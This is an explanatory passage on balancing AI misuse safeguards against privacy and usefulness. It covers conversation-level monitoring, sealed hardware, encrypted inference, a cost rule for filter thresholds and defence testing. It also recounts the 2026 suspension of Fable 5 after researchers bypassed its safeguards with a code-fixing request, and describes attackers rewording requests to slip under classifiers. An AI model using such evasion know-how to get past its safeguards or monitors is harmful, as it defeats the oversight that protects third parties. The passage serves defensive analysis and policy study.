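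Analyzing patterns across many conversations can reveal coordinated misuse that checking each conversation separately would miss. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to generate search engine spam, although no single conversation clearly broke Anthropic's rules.

Clio limits what analysts see, but it still needs stored conversations. It also has no guarantee like that of differential privacy, because it relies on models to recognise and remove private details. If a group needs at least 1,000 conversations to appear, an attack that one person spreads over ten will be absorbed into a larger group or not appear at all. Lowering the minimum would make that attack easier to find, but it would also make it easier to find the ten conversations of a patient with a rare disease. To block anyone in a suspicious group, analysts have to trace it back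 to particular accounts, which gives up the privacy of the people in it.

### Sealed hardware

The most direct way to keep a provider's employees from seeing customers' data is to process it on hardware they can't look into, which is called confidential computing. Before sending a request, the user's device gets a signed fingerprint of the server's software, a step called remote attestation. If the fingerprint matches a version that outsiders can inspect, the device encrypts the request so that only a server running that version can open it.

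Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, works this way for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the server software for inspection, leaves out the tools that would let its administrators log in and examine the servers, and deletes each request after answering it. Google announced a similar service for its Gemini models, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Metz reports that OpenAI is testing "private inference", which would hide prompts and answers from the company even during processing.

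A safeguard classifier can run inside such a system and release only a warning. But if the server deletes everything after each answer, as Apple's does, it can't connect one session with the next. To detect the attacks in this dispute, the provider would have to store encrypted records and let only approved safety software open them.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that this kind of hardware can support strong safeguards with better guarantees than a written policy. He lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are a serious difficulty because developers change their safeguards often, and with attestation each new version would need a new fingerprint and inspection. Anthropic, for example, replaced or retrained several of Fable 5's classifiers within three months.

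An alert can also leak information. If it gives one of eight categories and one of four severity levels, it has 32 possible values, far too few to carry a prompt. But the provider decides what the categories mean. If a detector flagged every conversation about a particular merger, a single alert would reveal that a customer was discussing it. Outsiders can rule this out only by inspecting the detector, and publishing it would help attackers evade it. An auditor bound to secrecy could inspect it, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

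The hardware has weaknesses too. In 2025, researchers extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems of this kind by attaching cheap equipment to the memory. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the provider and its data centre staff have.

### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware, because it lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. If E(*a*) is the encrypted form of *a*, the server can turn E(2) and E(3) into E(5) by addition or E(6) by multiplication, and only the user's key can decrypt the result. A language model mostly adds and multiplies numbers, so in principle a server could run one on a prompt it can't read.

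This isn't practical for large models today, because each encrypted operation takes far more computing than an ordinary one. The model's other operations have to be approximated, which adds more computing. A related method divides the data among several servers so that no single one can read it. PUMA, a 2023 system of this kind, took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. Later systems are faster, but the leading commercial models are much larger, and many write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

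Even a fast version would not let the provider detect misuse. The provider could run a safeguard classifier on the encrypted request, but the score would also be encrypted, and only the user could decrypt it.

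## How should an operator choose and test the balance?

An operator should set each filter by comparing the harm from a wrong block with the harm from a missed attack, so the best threshold differs between subjects. The operator should also test a defence's protection and its side effects on the same system at the same settings. The most drastic choice is to withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 after an order from the US government. European law requires organisations to pursue several of these aims together but doesn't specify how much of one they may give up for another.

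### The cost rule

Suppose a filter estimates that a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Let *B* be the cost of blocking an honest request and *M* the cost of missing an attack. Blocking is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so it costs (1 − *p*)*B* on average. Letting the request through costs *pM* on average. Blocking is cheaper when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* > *B*/(*B* + *M*).

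If a missed attack is 9 times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless request, the operator should block requests whose probability of harm is above 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the operator should block requests above 0.1%, even though 999 of every 1,000 requests at that threshold are harmless.

Using the same threshold for every subject is therefore a poor choice. When a nurse asks the hospital's assistant about a dangerous dose, a refusal may delay treatment, and a poisoner could find the same answer in a pharmacy handbook. A request for help making a virus more contagious has a much larger *M*, so the hospital should block it at a much lower probability. Operators can also improve the filter for one subject without changing the others, as Anthropic did when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August.

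*M* should include only the harm that the model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. The others are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could find the technique. These criteria can help an operator rank threats, but the operator still has to decide how many wrong refusals to accept to block each one.

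*B* depends on what the user gets instead. If an answer from a weaker model is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold in the second example falls from 0.1% to about 0.02%. A second check can be better still. If it is always correct and using it adds a loss of *c*, it has the lowest expected loss whenever *p* is between *c*/*M* and 1 − *c*/*B*. If *c* is a hundredth of *B* and *M* is 999 times *B*, that range is 0.001% to 99%. Real second checks make mistakes, so the useful range is narrower.

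The rule also requires a true probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the classifier gives a request a score of 0.9. In the training data, that score means odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful. If only one real request in 10,000 is harmful, the odds fall to 9 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.09%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the operator should let that request through.

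### Where the rule breaks down

Attackers adapt to the filter, which changes the probability that a request with a given score is harmful. Suppose the filter gives 20,000 requests a day a 0.05% probability of harm, below the blocking threshold of 0.1%, and 10 of them are harmful. If attackers learn to reword 90 harmful requests that used to be blocked so that they get the same score, 100 of 20,090 are now harmful. The true probability is about 0.5%, so under the rule the operator should block the whole group, including 19,990 honest requests. It would do better to retrain the classifier to separate the harmful requests from the honest ones, but it must first notice the change.

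Wrong blocks also harm different people than missed attacks do: the first harm honest users, while the second may harm people who have never used the service. A provider bears only part of either harm. Wrong blocks can lose it business. Joseph Perla, founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions. But the harm can also reach people who aren't the provider's customers, such as a patient whose doctor gets no answer or the target of a cyberattack.

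Asking the public doesn't produce a single ratio of *M* to *B* either. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing and mortgages. Each participant considered one setting and chose between pairs of flawed systems, such as a hiring system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct and an unbiased one that is often wrong. Their preferences among privacy, fairness and security depended heavily on the setting. After a pilot, the researchers removed the no-preference option, so some answers may reflect weak opinions. An operator still shouldn't assume that a balance people accept for mortgages will suit prison sentences.

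Catastrophic harm is especially hard to quantify. If one expert thinks that a missed request for help with a biological weapon is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and another thinks it is 100 million times as bad, their thresholds for refusing are 0.01% and 0.000001%. No operator can measure probabilities that small. Even to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a million is harmful, an operator would have to check about three million requests and find no harmful ones. For such subjects, an operator can instead limit how often expert attackers may succeed in tests, then choose the design that meets this limit with the fewest wrong refusals.

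### Testing a defence on every aim at once

A useful test runs the same model with and without the defence and keeps the settings fixed throughout. Otherwise a developer could report attack success at a strict threshold and false positives at a loose one, and the two results would not describe the same system.

| Aim | What to measure | What a weak test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Attack success against testers who know the defence, with the effort they spent | Fixed attacks don't adapt |
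| Utility | Share of ordinary tasks completed, with and without an attack | An agent that does nothing looks secure |
| Access | False positives for each group of honest users | An average hides small groups |
| Speed | Typical delay and the delay for the slowest requests | An average hides long waits |
| Computing | Extra computation per completed task | Failed tasks look cheap |
| Privacy | Membership inference at a low false positive rate, and what text the defence stores | A model can leak little while its logs hold everything |

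Small groups of users need their own test samples. If a filter blocks none of *n* honest requests, the tester can be 95% confident that the filter's false positive rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 0.1% for each group therefore takes about 3,000 requests from each. If a pooled test of 3,000 requests includes only 15 from biologists and the filter blocks none, its false positive rate for biologists could still be as high as 18%.

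An operator can then apply the cost rule to the test results to choose between designs. Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks. In a fixed test, filter X catches 90 of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of honest requests, or about 500. Filter Y catches 95 and wrongly blocks 0.4%, or about 4,000. Y stops five more attacks but makes 3,500 more wrong blocks, so it is better only if a missed attack is more than 700 times as bad as a wrong block. Now suppose that in an adaptive test, where attackers know the filters, 40 attacks get past X and only 15 get past Y. Y now stops 25 more attacks for the same 3,500 extra wrong blocks, so it is better if a missed attack is more than 140 times as bad. An operator that puts the ratio at 300 would choose X after the fixed test and Y after the adaptive one.

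Published research rarely provides everything an operator needs for such a comparison. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers on the security of AI agents and found no kind of defence that did well on robustness, coverage, overhead and scalability together. Stronger protection consistently used more time and tokens. The survey also reports a lack of measures, other than attack success rate, for comparing results across all the tests. A reader can therefore often compare how well two defences stop attacks but not how much useful work each prevents.

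Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, attributes the shortage of usable defences partly to publishing incentives. A researcher can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model under favourable conditions, but reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt, without making the system much slower or less useful. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 reviews and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In 15 other surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1.

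These counts are only indirect evidence about rewards, because they depend on which topics the reviews cover. A review of one type of attack will cite many attack papers, and the most lopsided one cites 34 for every defence paper. The differences between conferences are better evidence. Among papers from security conferences and journals, those on attacks outnumbered those on defences by 2.1 to 1, while several leading machine learning conferences had slightly more defence papers. Zhang also points out that companies often keep their defences secret, so defences may be less scarce than published work suggests.

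The stricter standard for defences is still right for anyone deciding whether to install them, because a defence that works only against weak attackers gives false reassurance. Researchers could apply the same standard to attacks by reporting how much access and effort each one needs. Operators could then judge whether a published attack is a realistic threat to their own systems.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

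Withdrawing a model blocks every request, including harmless ones. Under the cost rule, withdrawal makes sense only if the attacks it prevents would do more damage than the loss of all legitimate use, and no narrower block would prevent them.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of security defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces what followed to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, whose researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, Jassy raised the problem with the White House on 11 June. Senior officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. Anthropic's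 chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow.

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government cited national security powers but gave no details of its concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

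On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that this permission also covered the institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. By then, the public had been without Fable 5 for almost 19 days, after only three days of access.

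TechCentral's *Washington backs down on Anthropic AI export curbs* reports that, in return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again. Programmers also got Fable 5 back with the new classifier that flags more of their harmless requests.

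### Was the suspension justified?

The government's case is hard to assess. In June, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI adviser David Sacks said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method. The officials' evidence is unclear, and Anthropic disputed the suggestion.

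Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for stopping access first and settling the technical merits later when officials fear that foreigners could obtain dangerous capabilities. The argument is reasonable because officials can reverse a suspension but can't undo an attack. If a suspension would prevent an attack 50 times as damaging as the suspension itself, it is worthwhile when officials think the attack is more than 2% likely.

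However, the suspension would prevent little if attackers could use another model. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 wrote code to exploit a flaw in only one case, and that all eight other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The company's first statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic ran these tests itself. It is also the source for the claim that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

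The suspension did a lot of harm and prevented almost nothing if Anthropic's tests are right, but a short suspension was defensible if Sacks's description is right. The two sides could have narrowed this disagreement by running the Amazon technique on other public models in front of an independent tester and publishing the results, with any dangerous details removed.

The order was also broad. It took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders, although the reported bypass concerned safeguards on Fable 5. Semafor reports that officials worried about Mythos partners with close links to China, which may have been a separate reason for the government to include it. Anthropic argues that a general standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. This is a strong objection to a general rule, but a weaker one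 to a short suspension based on evidence of unusual danger.

Critics also questioned the use of export controls. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time they had been used to restrict access to an AI model. He thinks the legal basis is plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export, since the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access. A related problem, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is that the order covered the models themselves and did not identify any particular controlled output. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. That objection applies more to a downloadable model than to Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off, but the company still couldn't separate foreign users from Americans.

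It was also unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, so the concern was not only with Anthropic. Gold (2026), in *US government allows Anthropic limited release of AI model*, writes that the episode highlighted the lack of a consistent regulatory framework. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

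An operator can respond to a bypass without shutting everyone out if it has already built and tested ways to switch off one subject, tool or group of accounts. For example, Anthropic might have blocked all cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 while it retrained the classifier, much as it was already blocking almost all biology requests. The reported technique essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, so a block wide enough to stop it would have affected many ordinary programmers, but office workers and students could have kept using the model.

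### What European law requires

Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations that process personal data to provide security "appropriate to the risk", taking into account the cost of the measures and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The measures it lists include maintaining the confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of systems, restoring access to data promptly after an incident, and regularly testing security. A hospital that shut down its records assistant at every suspected attack would protect confidentiality but might fail to provide the availability that the article also lists.

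Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. High-risk uses include screening job candidates and assessing people's credit, but using a powerful model does not by itself make an ordinary chatbot high-risk.

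These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Neither law sets a rule for how much of one aim an operator may give up for another. In the résumé-screening study described earlier, the defence that stopped the most attacks also rejected the most honest candidates. Article 15 requires "appropriate" accuracy and cybersecurity from a résumé-screening system, but it doesn't specify how many honest candidates an employer may turn away to stop one who cheats.
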